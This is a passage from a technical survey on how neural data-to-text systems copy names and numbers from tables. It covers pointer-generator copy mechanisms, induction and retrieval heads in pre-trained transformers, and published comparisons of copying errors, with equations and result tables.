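The model learns *v*, the *W* matrices and *b*. An ordinary model uses the weights $a_i^t$ only to compute an average of the input vectors, $h_t^* = \sum_i a_i^t h_i$. It then uses this average and $s_t$ to compute $P_{\text{vocab}}$, a probability for each word in its vocabulary.

The pointer-generator also treats the attention weights as probabilities of copying each input word. To combine the two sets of probabilities, it computes a number between 0 and 1,

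$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^{\top} h_t^* + w_s^{\top} s_t + w_x^{\top} x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the previous word and σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. Let $A_t(w)$ be the sum of the attention weights $a_i^t$ at all the input positions that hold the word *w*. The probability of writing *w* next is then

$$P(w) = (1-p_{\text{gen}})\,A_t(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

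The first term is zero for a word that is not in the input, and the second is zero for a word outside the vocabulary. The copy mechanism adds 1,153 parameters to a model of 21.5 million.

Suppose a model has written "Leading the Herons with 24 points was" and the next word should be "Okoro". Let $p_{\text{gen}}$ be 0.2, with attention of 0.7 on "Okoro" and 0.25 on "Brandt", and let neither name be in the vocabulary. Then

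$$P(\text{Okoro}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56, \qquad P(\text{Brandt}) = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

The remaining 0.24 goes to the vocabulary and the rest of the input. Greedy decoding outputs "Okoro", while random sampling outputs "Brandt" one time in five. A misspelling such as "Okono" has zero probability because it is in neither the vocabulary nor the input. The mechanism therefore preserves the spelling of a copied name, but attention determines which name is copied. If the two weights were swapped, the model would most likely credit Brandt with Okoro's points. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) attributes factual errors in pointer-generator summaries to attention that moves to the wrong part of the article.

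The model learns when to copy without direct supervision, since training only raises the probability of each correct word. If that word is outside the vocabulary, the model can raise its probability only by lowering $p_{\text{gen}}$ and moving attention to the right position. But if the word is in both the vocabulary and the input, the model can also raise its probability by generating it. A training set with few different names therefore provides little training signal for copying them.

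The mechanism can also copy too much. In See and colleagues' experiments, the average $p_{\text{gen}}$ was 0.53 at the end of training but only 0.17 on test articles. They think this is because the model receives the correct preceding words during training but has to rely on its own at test time. The model also tended to repeat itself, which they largely fixed with "coverage". This keeps a running total $c_i^t$ of the attention each input position has received and adds a penalty of $\sum_i \min(a_i^t, c_i^t)$ for returning to the same positions.

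The benefit for tables does not always show up in BLEU. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, added this kind of copying to a system that writes short biographies. BLEU hardly changed (24.5 to 24.6 out of 100), but PARENT, which also compares the text with the table, rose from 48.3 to 51.9.

### Copying records, training the switch and copying letters

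A system that copies from a basketball table has to pick the right number from many. Wiseman and colleagues compared two ways of copying values from RotoWire records. The "joint" version assigns probabilities to the records and all vocabulary words together. The "conditional" version first predicts whether to copy, then assigns probabilities only among the records. Of the facts extracted from the generated text, 47% matched the table for the joint version, 71% for the conditional version, and 99% for a simple template program. Some of the conditional version's gain over the joint version may come from training, because it also learned directly which records matched each copied value.

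Even the conditional version made basic mistakes. In one game report it gave both teams the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses, and then wrote that the Rockets managed to "out-rebound the Rockets 49-49".

*May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) trains the copy switch directly. The loss adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p_{\text{gen}})$ when the correct word appears in the input, to encourage copying, and $-\log p_{\text{gen}}$ otherwise. On RotoWire, this raised the share of extracted facts that matched the table from 87% for a pointer-generator to 93%. A version encouraged to copy only out-of-vocabulary words reached 95%, close to the human summaries' 96%, but its BLEU was lower than the pointer-generator's (14.2 against 16.3).

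This training still does not teach the model which cell a number came from. If Okoro had 7 rebounds and Brandt had 7 assists, training would reward the model equally for attending to either 7.

In *Copy Mechanism and Tailored Training for Character-based Data-to-text Generation*, Roberti, Bonetta and colleagues (2019) applied the pointer-generator to single characters. A character model can spell any name without placeholders, but it has to keep copying for many steps in a row, so they made $p_{\text{gen}}$ depend on its own previous value. They also made a harder version of E2E, called E2E+, in which the restaurant names in the test set never occur in training. A character model without copying changed "La Mirabelle" to "La Memaini" and its food from Iraqi to Iranian, while the model with copying got both right. The copying model's BLEU was 0.62, against 0.38 for the model without copying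 and 0.63 for a system that used delexicalisation. However, the copying model also had an extra training step that rebuilt the input from the text.

When Roberti and colleagues trained this model on the original E2E, which has few different names, it typically copied only the first letter of a value and generated the rest from memory. When they trained it on E2E+, it copied whole names.

### A test on rare and unseen names

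Shimorina and Gardent compared delexicalisation with copying by training the same kind of network in four ways: with neither method, with copying and coverage, with delexicalisation, and with both. They used two training-test splits of each dataset, E2E and WebNLG. The ordinary split only ensures that no complete input appears in both training and test data, so a test input can consist entirely of parts seen in training. In the stricter split, four E2E restaurant names appeared only in the test set, and no WebNLG triple appeared in both sets, though the names in a test triple could still appear in other training triples.

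One judge then checked the outputs for 40 E2E inputs and 44 WebNLG inputs. The table gives the percentage of input items that each system expressed correctly. An item is a restaurant attribute in E2E and one part of a triple in WebNLG.

| Dataset and division | Neither | Copying | Delexicalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, ordinary | 82% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| E2E, new names | 72% | 83% | 96% | 94% |
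| WebNLG, ordinary | 69% | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| WebNLG, new triples | 10% | 41% | 70% | 77% |

Using both methods gave the best result in three of the four rows. In the fourth, delexicalisation alone was ahead by only about three items, which means little with one judge and 40 inputs.

The larger difference is between copying and delexicalisation on unfamiliar material. The two were almost equal on the ordinary splits, but copying was 13 points behind on new E2E names and 29 points behind on new WebNLG triples. Copying also had a higher slot error rate on the full E2E test set with new names, at 17% compared with 5% for delexicalisation.

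The copying system often replaced an unseen restaurant name with a familiar one. Given a coffee shop called Cocum near The Rice Boat, it wrote "Near The Rice Boat there is a coffee shop called Fitzbillies." The name Fitzbillies occurs in 2,371 training examples. The pointer-generator equation allows this error because a name in the vocabulary can get a high probability from $P_{\text{vocab}}$ even if it is not in the input. E2E has only 34 restaurant names, so the model could learn to generate them all with little copying.

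WebNLG outputs had more kinds of errors. One input gave the number of floors and the completion date of 108 St Georges Terrace, a building in Perth. In the stricter division, the copying system wrote "108 Georges Terrace completionDate were created by 108 Georges", while both systems with delexicalisation made no errors on this input. About half of the copying system's WebNLG outputs that the judge examined in this division contained repetition, despite the coverage penalty.

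Zhou and Lampouras later tested similar methods alongside mBART, a pre-trained model that has no copy mechanism and writes names as sequences of word pieces. The table shows BLEU scores on WebNLG inputs from categories absent from the fine-tuning data.

| System | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces, no pre-training | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character-level copying | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Delexicalisation with corrected word forms | 0.32 | 0.21 |
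| mBART | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| mBART with delexicalisation, corrector also based on mBART | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Copying failed in Russian because many input values were in English, so the input often lacked the right word to copy. In English, mBART did much better than the systems with copying or delexicalisation alone. Word pieces alone cannot explain this, since the model that used them without pre-training scored only 0.07 BLEU. BLEU does not measure how many names were correct, but the result suggests that pre-training enabled mBART to handle unfamiliar input without a separate copy mechanism.

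## How a pre-trained model copies without a copy mechanism

mBART handled unfamiliar WebNLG inputs with only word pieces and ordinary attention. A pointer-generator uses its attention weights directly as probabilities of copying each input word. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all pre-trained language models, cannot do this. Information from a table cell has to travel through the network as a vector and come out as a high score for the right token. Researchers have worked out much of how this happens, though mostly on tasks other than data-to-text generation.

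### Copying a name one token at a time

GPT-2 can spell any name because it builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so Harkous and colleagues needed no delexicalisation. Suppose the software splits "Okoro" into "Ok" and "oro", and the model has just written "Dana Ok". It can finish the name in four steps:

1. Each layer contains many attention heads, which are small attention units that work side by side. A head in an early layer passes information from each token to the next one, so the position in the table that holds "oro" also records that "Ok" came just before it.
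2. A head in a later layer compares the newly written "Ok" with these records. The position of "oro" matches, so it gets most of the attention weight.
3. This head adds information about "oro" to the vector *h*, from which the model predicts the next token.
4. The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary against *h*, and softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

The information added in step 3 raises the logit of "oro". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that copying takes two layers because "oro" and the second "Ok" share no information at first. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so a misspelling such as "Okono" is always possible, however unlikely.

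### Induction heads

The head in steps 2 and 3 is an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify such heads by using a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from its knowledge of language. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's logit.

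Olsson and colleagues then removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction that came from having more preceding text. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same point in training as this improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models then did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

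Induction can also favour the wrong name. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book during training. When induction heads formed, the model became much better at predicting the "leys" in "The Dursleys", a name that had appeared earlier in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

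Some heads copy meanings instead of single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found "concept" induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and carry information about the whole word. They then disabled each kind of head in Llama 2 and three other models of similar size:

- Without the concept heads, Llama 2 got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy text exactly.
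- Without the token heads, it could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still copy lists of English words.

With its top 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it should have copied. It kept most of the meaning but changed the word order and left out "not without pleasure". Llama 3, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote different code that did the same thing. The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models.

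These results suggest that a model can copy "Barack Obama" either way but needs token heads to copy a product code or an unfamiliar surname. Feucht and colleagues did not test codes or rare names specifically.

### Finding the right place in the input

Once the model has written "Ok", an induction head can supply "oro" by copying it from the table. But the model first has to choose Okoro over Brandt, and an induction head may not help with that choice, because the words the model has just written may not appear anywhere in the table for it to match.

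Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that locate information in a long input. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that it answered. They counted a head as copying a token if the head's highest attention weight was on that token in the needle at the moment the model wrote it. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head *h* copied, then

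$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model had an average score above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score.

Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less harm. In one test, the model had to find a sentence stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, its answer was fluent but suggested the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads also lowered Mistral's F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

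The retrieval heads could also fail when none were disabled. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input, which had nothing to do with the question. When it answered with the wrong piece of the text, the heads were active but attending to the wrong place, an error like crediting Brandt with Okoro's points.

None of these experiments had a model write text from a table. The needle was also deliberately unlike the text around it, while a number in a table is usually surrounded by similar numbers. It is still reasonable to expect fine-tuned data-to-text models to use the same heads, because Wu and colleagues found that further training left them largely unchanged, with correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of the original and further-trained models. But the models they tested, like those of Feucht and colleagues, process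 input and output as one sequence. T5 and BART read the input with a separate network, so their copying may work differently.

The direct evidence from data-to-text models is about their outputs. In *Towards Table-to-Text Generation with Numerical Reasoning*, Suadaa, Kamigaito and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 to describe tables of results from scientific papers. They explain that subword tokens and attention let such models draw on their input, but report that the generated text often doesn't match the table.

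### Why repetition makes copying harder

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a transformer with two layers can copy very long strings by a simple method. It takes the last *n* tokens it has written, finds the same *n* tokens in the input and writes whatever comes next. This works as long as no series of *n* tokens occurs twice, so the probability of an error is at most the probability of such a repetition. For a random string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*, that probability is below

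$$L^2 D^{-n}$$

For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, the limit is about 20% if the model matches four letters at a time and 0.8% if it matches five.

To see whether trained models use this method, Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer to copy random strings and then tested it on strings with a repeated section. Repeating up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell when five or more were repeated. This suggests the model was matching about five tokens at a time.

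A linearised table repeats its headings in every row. In the Herons table, "rebounds" comes before both 7 and 11, so matching that word alone does not determine which number to copy. The model can find the right number by matching "points 24, rebounds" instead, unless another player also scored 24.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested pre-trained Pythia models, which copied ordinary text more accurately than the same text with its words shuffled. Knowing which words usually go together evidently helps with copying, but it helps much less with a list of measurements or serial numbers.

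### Copying errors in current models

Models often copy without being asked. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of their reasoning on long problems repeats the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20% (Claude) and 44% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, more than half of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

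Recent models can easily copy text exactly when it does not repeat itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of the same letter. Some outputs were far too long and others too short. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times, never for a random string. Tokenisation can obscure the length of such runs. For example, one OpenAI tokeniser turns 300 copies of "b" into 75 identical tokens of four letters each.

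*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on input closer to a data table. The models had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list without changing them. Some of the measurements followed a repeating wave. The models also had to copy strings made of two symbols. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

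These scores count a copy as wrong if it has even one error. If errors were independent, a model that copied 500 values perfectly half the time would get only about one value in 720 wrong. But errors probably aren't independent, because a model that loses its place in a repeating list can get many values wrong at once.

In a separate test, Wen and colleagues repeated a short pattern until it filled 1,000 tokens and then randomly changed some of them. All three models copied more accurately when more tokens had changed, because fewer exact repetitions were left. The researchers found a likely reason in a small model that they trained themselves. When it failed to copy correctly, its last layer attended to the correct position but also to nearby wrong ones at regular intervals.

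Information about position can resolve such ambiguity. Wen and colleagues changed how a model represents position by giving each token a row number and a column number, with a new row after every line break. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with and without this change. The changed model correctly copied 87% of the longest two-symbol strings of a kind not used in training, while the standard model copied none.

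Neither group tested tables with nearly identical rows, such as rows for two players who differ in a single statistic. Their results suggest such rows would cause errors, but real tables are usually shorter and less repetitive than the groups' test inputs.

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models, most from 2024 and 2025, to copy lists of 28-digit decimals into Python code.

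| Numbers in the list | Copied exactly, average of all models | Copied exactly by gpt-oss-120b, the best model | Runs with every number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 41% |
| 300 | 16% | 74% | 0% |
| 500 | 7% | 36% | 0% |

Much of this decline probably has little to do with copying digits. With 500 numbers, 57% of the outputs contained none of the right numbers, and the best output contained only 271. Haque and colleagues think models often stopped early or began writing something else, and they could not rule out a limit on output length. They checked only for exact matches, so they could not distinguish a missing number from an altered one.

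### A simple model of a copying error

A rough calculation shows how the input and pre-training can combine to produce an error. Let *p* be the probability of the right token. Its log-odds are the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Suppose they are the sum of *s*, the support from the input, and *m*, the log-odds that pre-training alone would give the token:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s + m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+m)}}$$

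This is a simplification, since later layers can change or combine the two contributions in more complicated ways. The values below are invented.

| Next token | Support from input (*s*) | Prior from pre-training (*m*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an unusual name | +5 | −2 | 95% |
| The same, with weak attention to the name | +1 | −2 | 27% |
| End of a familiar name | +5 | +3 | 99.97% |
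| A digit, when all ten are equally likely | +5 | −2.2 | 94% |

If only one other token is a likely choice, greedy decoding picks the right token whenever the sum is positive, so it would get every row right except the second.

Rare names are riskier to copy because they usually have more tokens. If a name has six tokens and the model gives each a 99% probability, the whole name comes out right 94% of the time, assuming errors are independent. The first token often matters most, because once the model has written it, the rest of the name may match only one place in the input. With a probability of 95% for the first token and 99.9% for each of the other five, the whole name still comes out right about 94% of the time, but most errors would be a different name rather than a misspelling. When names begin alike, the difficult choice comes at a later token. In a table that lists San Francisco,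 San Diego and San Jose, it comes after "San".

Pre-training helps less with copying numbers, since the earlier digits of a serial number do little to predict the next one. Some tokenisers give each digit its own token, while others group up to three digits. Grouping reduces the 28 digits in Haque and colleagues' decimals to about ten tokens, but the model must choose each group of three from 1,000 possibilities. In either case, one wrong token can turn 1,240 into 7,240.

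An error rate of 1% per token is far too high an estimate for straightforward copying by current models. A model that copies 1,000 random letters perfectly 95% of the time miscopies only about one letter in 20,000, again assuming independent errors. At that rate, a model should almost never miscopy the digits of a two-digit score.

Nearly identical rows cause a different problem, which stronger copying does not solve. If a head attends equally to Okoro's 24 and Brandt's 15, it raises both logits by about the same amount, so the odds between the two numbers depend on whatever else favours one of them.

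## Accuracy of pre-trained models with and without a copy mechanism

Pre-trained models can copy names and numbers through attention alone, but not necessarily as accurately as models with a copy mechanism. The cleanest test would be to train the same pre-trained model twice, with and without the mechanism, and have people count the factual errors in its texts. Most published comparisons also change something else, such as the model's size or how it was trained. Together, they suggest that pre-training prevents many more errors than a copy mechanism does. Adding a copy mechanism to a pre-trained model has helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

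### T5 against a system that copies

Kale and Rastogi compared T5-Large, a pre-trained model with 770 million parameters and no copy mechanism, with DualEnc, the best WebNLG system at the time. DualEnc, which was not pre-trained, uses one network to order the triples and then a recurrent network with a copy mechanism to write the text.

Raters judged the outputs for 500 inputs, half from domains in the training data and half from new ones. Three people rated each output, and the majority decided whether it was accurate. The raters also scored how natural it sounded, from 1 to 3.

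| System | Accurate, familiar domains | Accurate, new domains | Naturalness, familiar | Naturalness, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEnc (copying) | 89.2% | 66% | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| T5-Large (no copying) | 92.0% | 90.0% | 2.39 | 2.33 |

With 250 inputs in each group, chance could easily explain the 2.8-point difference on familiar domains, but not the 24-point difference on new ones.

However, the larger gap may have little to do with copying. Kale and Rastogi show four pairs of DualEnc and T5 outputs from new domains, and DualEnc gets the names, dates and places right in all four. Its mistakes are in how it expresses relations. Given the christening date of the ship AIDAstella, DualEnc wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" on that day, while T5 wrote that it was christened. DualEnc turned a singer's genre into "Andra singer is rhythm and blues," while T5 wrote that Andra is a singer who plays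 rhythm and blues. Four chosen examples are weak evidence, but they fit Kale and Rastogi's own diagnosis that DualEnc struggles to put relations into words.

The accuracy ratings do not distinguish between omissions, wrong names and garbled relations. Raters saw up to three reference texts and decided whether the output conveyed the same information. Any of the three errors could make a text fail, so the 10% of T5's texts rated inaccurate is not a hallucination rate.

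The size of the pre-trained model also matters. The table shows BLEU scores on the same dataset.

| System | Parameters | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualEnc | | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 62.6 | 38.8 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 62.8 | 52.0 |

T5-Small did only slightly better than DualEnc on new domains, so a human evaluation of the smallest model might have found a much narrower gap.

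Kale and Rastogi measured copying more directly on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations with a booking assistant, by calculating the share of responses that left out at least one value from the input. It was 1.27% for T5-Small and 0.86% for T5-3B, compared with 12.14% for an earlier Transformer system. These figures are approximate because the script used to calculate them looks for exact matches and does not cover every slot. Still, T5 seldom lost a value in this domain, even at its smallest size and without a copy mechanism.

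### Errors by type

Yin and Wan trained five models on E2E, WikiBio, WebNLG and ToTTo: a Transformer without pre-training, the same kind of model with a pointer-generator, T5-small, T5-base and BART-base. Two annotators per text then marked every error in the models' output for 80 inputs from each dataset, 1,600 texts in all. Annotators could skip confusing texts, and Yin and Wan replaced those on which the two annotators disagreed too much, so the sample may contain too few difficult cases.

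The results are weighted scores, not percentages of texts with errors. For each error type *t*,

$$\text{error score}_t = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{e \in E_t} \alpha_e L_e}{\text{total number of words}}$$

where $E_t$ is the set of errors of that type, $L_e$ is the number of words in the error and $\alpha_e$ is 1 for a minor error, 3 for a major one and 7 for a critical one. An omission counts as one word. In 80 texts of 22 words each, a single wrong word marked as critical adds 0.4 points.

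The next table averages the scores over the four datasets.

| Error type | Transformer | Transformer with copying | T5-small | T5-base | BART-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted input facts | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Content absent from the input | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unneeded content from the input | 2.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Omissions | 10.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

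A copy mechanism clearly helped the Transformer that had no pre-training. It reduced distortions on E2E, WebNLG and ToTTo, though they rose slightly on WikiBio, from 2.73 to 2.97. But all three pre-trained models had lower average error scores than the Transformer with copying, for every type of error in the table.

The copying model's weakness was unneeded content, which Yin and Wan call "Addition". On ToTTo, where the text should cover only the highlighted cells, the Addition score rose from 4.38 without copying to 11.01 with it. Yin and Wan suggest that the model tends to copy long stretches of the input and has trouble stopping. The omission score fell from 19.74 to 7.48 on the same texts, so the model was including more of the table in general, whether or not it was needed. If the 80 sentences averaged 20 words, the rise in additions amounts to about 35 unneeded words marked as major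 errors, which half a dozen sentences with a long copied phrase would be enough to cause.

T5-base had no additions on any dataset. Its score for content absent from the input ranged from 0 on E2E to 1.86 on ToTTo. Distortions were more common, with scores from 1.60 to 4.38. A copy mechanism might not prevent such errors, since the wrong name can also come from the input. For example, one WebNLG output wrongly called Georgetown the largest city in Williamson County when both cities' names were in the input.

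Pre-training did not reduce errors on every dataset. On E2E, the copying Transformer had fewer distortions than T5-small (3.56 against 5.18) and fewer omissions (2.45 against 5.06). E2E has about 50,000 training examples about a small set of restaurants, so a model can learn the task well without pre-training on other text. On ToTTo, whose tables cover many subjects, T5-small's distortion score was 5.36 and the copying Transformer's was 13.47.

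Yin and Wan did not add copying to T5 or BART, so their results leave open whether it would have removed the remaining errors.

### Teaching GPT-2 when to copy

In *Few-Shot NLG with Pre-Trained Language Model*, Chen, Eavani and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 a copy switch like the pointer-generator's and trained it on 50 to 500 examples about people, books or songs from Wikipedia. A newly added network read the table, and GPT-2 wrote the text.

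With so few examples, ordinary training might not teach the model when to copy, especially since GPT-2 could already spell many of the table's values. Chen and colleagues therefore located the table values in each training text and added a penalty for not copying them:

$$L = L_c + \lambda \sum_{j \in M} \left(1 - p_{\text{copy}}^{\,j}\right)$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary training loss, *M* is the set of positions where the text matches a table value, and $p_{\text{copy}}^{\,j}$ is the model's probability of copying at position *j*. The value of λ is 0.7.

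The table below gives their results for biographies, with 200 training examples. For the human evaluation, three workers checked each of 500 sampled texts against its input table and counted the facts that the table supported and those that it contradicted or did not contain. For the naturalness score, raters chose the better of two texts without seeing the input table.

| System | BLEU | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Naturalness |
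|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 6.1 | | | |
| Recurrent network with switch | 21.3 | 2.57 | 2.17 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 with switch, no pre-training | 15.3 | | | |
| Pre-trained GPT-2 with switch, no copy penalty | 31.3 | 3.54 | 1.30 | 1.63 |
| Pre-trained GPT-2 with switch and copy penalty | 36.1 | 3.64 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| Human reference texts | | 4.25 | 0.84 | 1.85 |

Without the copy penalty, unsupported facts rose from 1.12 to 1.30 per text, or from 24% to 27% of all facts counted. Naturalness rose from 1.59 to 1.63. Chen and colleagues report statistical significance for GPT-2's gains over the recurrent network, but not for these smaller differences. The references had 0.84 unsupported facts per text, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still have produced unsupported facts.

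Both versions of GPT-2 in this comparison had the copy switch, and only the extra training signal differed. The experiment did not include a pre-trained GPT-2 without the switch, so it does not measure the effect of copying on that model. It does isolate two other effects. Adding the switch to the recurrent network raised BLEU from 6.1 to 21.3, and pre-training GPT-2 raised it from 15.3 to 36.1 when both versions had the switch.

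One of the test tables described Andri Ibo, an Indonesian football defender. The recurrent network without a switch wrote about Vasco Emanuel Freitas instead. Adding the switch corrected the name, but the network wrote it twice in a row and described Ibo as an international cricketer. Only the pre-trained GPT-2 with the switch also got his profession right, writing that Ibo is an Indonesian defender who plays for Persipura Jayapura.

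### Adding copying to a pre-trained model, or removing it

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prefix-Controlled Generator*, come closest to filling that gap, with BART-large instead of GPT-2. They used the same three domains and added Chen and colleagues' switch to BART. They kept BART's own weights fixed and trained the switch and a "prefix", a series of vectors placed before the input. The table gives PARENT scores after training on 100 examples. PARENT compares the generated text with both the reference text and the input table.

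| BART-large | People | Books | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, no switch | 41.4 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| Prefix trained, no switch | 46.0 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| Prefix trained, with switch | 41.7 | 37.2 | 39.4 |

With similar training, the version with the copy switch scored 4 to 7 points lower than the version without it. Its BLEU was about the same on people, lower on books and higher on songs, so the loss was mainly in agreement with the table, which copying was supposed to improve.

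Luo and colleagues found that the words the model picked while copying were far from the ones it should have copied. They think prefix training and learning to copy have conflicting aims, so the switch doesn't train effectively, especially with few examples. The result therefore counts against a poorly trained switch more than against copying in general. With 500 examples, the version with the switch scored 50.5 on people, compared with 45.5 for a fully trained BART without one, and the two scored nearly the same on songs.

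*TWT* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct test, in which a model has to finish a sentence that a user has begun about a table. The test sentences break off just before a fact from the table or a number calculated from it, so this is a fairly demanding test of factual accuracy. The model started from the weights of BERT, an earlier pre-trained Google model, and had a pointer-generator with a copy penalty like Chen and colleagues'. Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Fact coverage is the share of the table facts in the reference ending that appeared in the model's ending.

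| Version, tested on sentences from ToTTo | Fact coverage | PARENT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 38.0% | 10.2 | 33.5 |
| Without the copy mechanism | 37.6% | 10.2 | 33.0 |
| Without restricted attention to the table | 31.5% | 8.3 | 30.8 |

When Li and colleagues tested their model that started from BERT, removing the copy mechanism hardly changed the results, but removing the restriction on attention did much more damage. That restriction lets the model look only at the table's title and similar context, and at the rows and columns of the facts the user has already mentioned. If the sentence begins with a governor's name, for instance, the restriction directs the model to that governor's row. This fits the evidence from retrieval heads that finding the right cell is harder for a pre-trained model than reproducing its contents. Li and colleagues did not try removing the copy mechanism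 from their T5 version, which had higher fact coverage (46.7%).

Increasing the weight of the copy penalty could also make the model leave out correct information. At a weight of 0.4, the model correctly wrote that Daniel Henry Chamberlain was governor of South Carolina "from 1874 to 1876", but at 1.0 it left out the dates. Li and colleagues found that higher weights generally made the text shorter, because the model became less likely to write words that were not in the table.

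### Placeholders for numbers and comparisons

Suadaa and colleagues tested a different kind of copying on tables of results from scientific papers. A good description of such a table has to compare numbers as well as repeat them, so their software calculated the highest and lowest values and some differences in advance.

The copying method was a form of delexicalisation in which placeholders could also stand for the pre-computed results. For example, a model could learn to write that "header_max" achieves a higher "metric_max". When filling in the placeholders, the software gave priority to values from the same row, to match each model's name with its own score.

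They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 with four ways of writing the table as text. The table shows PARENT scores without and with placeholders.

| Input | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with copying | T5 | T5 with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of headings and values | 6.6 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Sentences stating the values | 6.5 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Sentences stating the pre-computed results | 7.7 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
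| Both kinds of sentence | 8.1 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

GPT-2 never learned to use the placeholders and produced strings such as "the: the, the: and". T5 learned to use them, but its score usually fell a little.

People rated T5 with a copy mechanism more favourably than T5 without one. For each of 30 tables, three graduate students checked the descriptions and counted the right and wrong statements. They separated descriptive facts, which repeat a number from the table, from inferred facts, such as which system scored highest.

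| System | Descriptive, right | Descriptive, wrong | Inferred, right | Inferred, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template program | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 1.94 |
| T5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| T5 with copying | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The figures are averages per description. With a copy mechanism, the share of T5's inferred facts that were wrong fell from 69% to 43%. Over 30 descriptions, that means about 17 wrong statements instead of 33.

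Part of this gain may come from the pre-computed comparisons rather than from copying. Suadaa and colleagues gave each model the input format that worked best for it on automatic scores, which was the values alone for plain T5 and the values with the pre-computed results for T5 with copying. Plain T5 would therefore have had to infer which number was highest. But the pre-computed comparisons did not always help. In one example, a version of T5 that had them but no placeholders generated a false statement that a system had the highest recall, when its score was 82.2 and another system's was 83.7.

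The experiment also provides very little evidence about whether T5 can copy a number, because T5 stated only about 0.12 descriptive facts per description, or three or four in the whole sample. It avoided wrong numbers mainly by writing hardly any. GPT-2 wrote many more descriptive facts, and 97% of them were wrong. The dataset had only about 1,300 tables, some of which were held back for testing, and pre-training alone evidently did not make GPT-2 copy reliably. The template program, which inserts values into fixed sentences, was by far the most accurate system.

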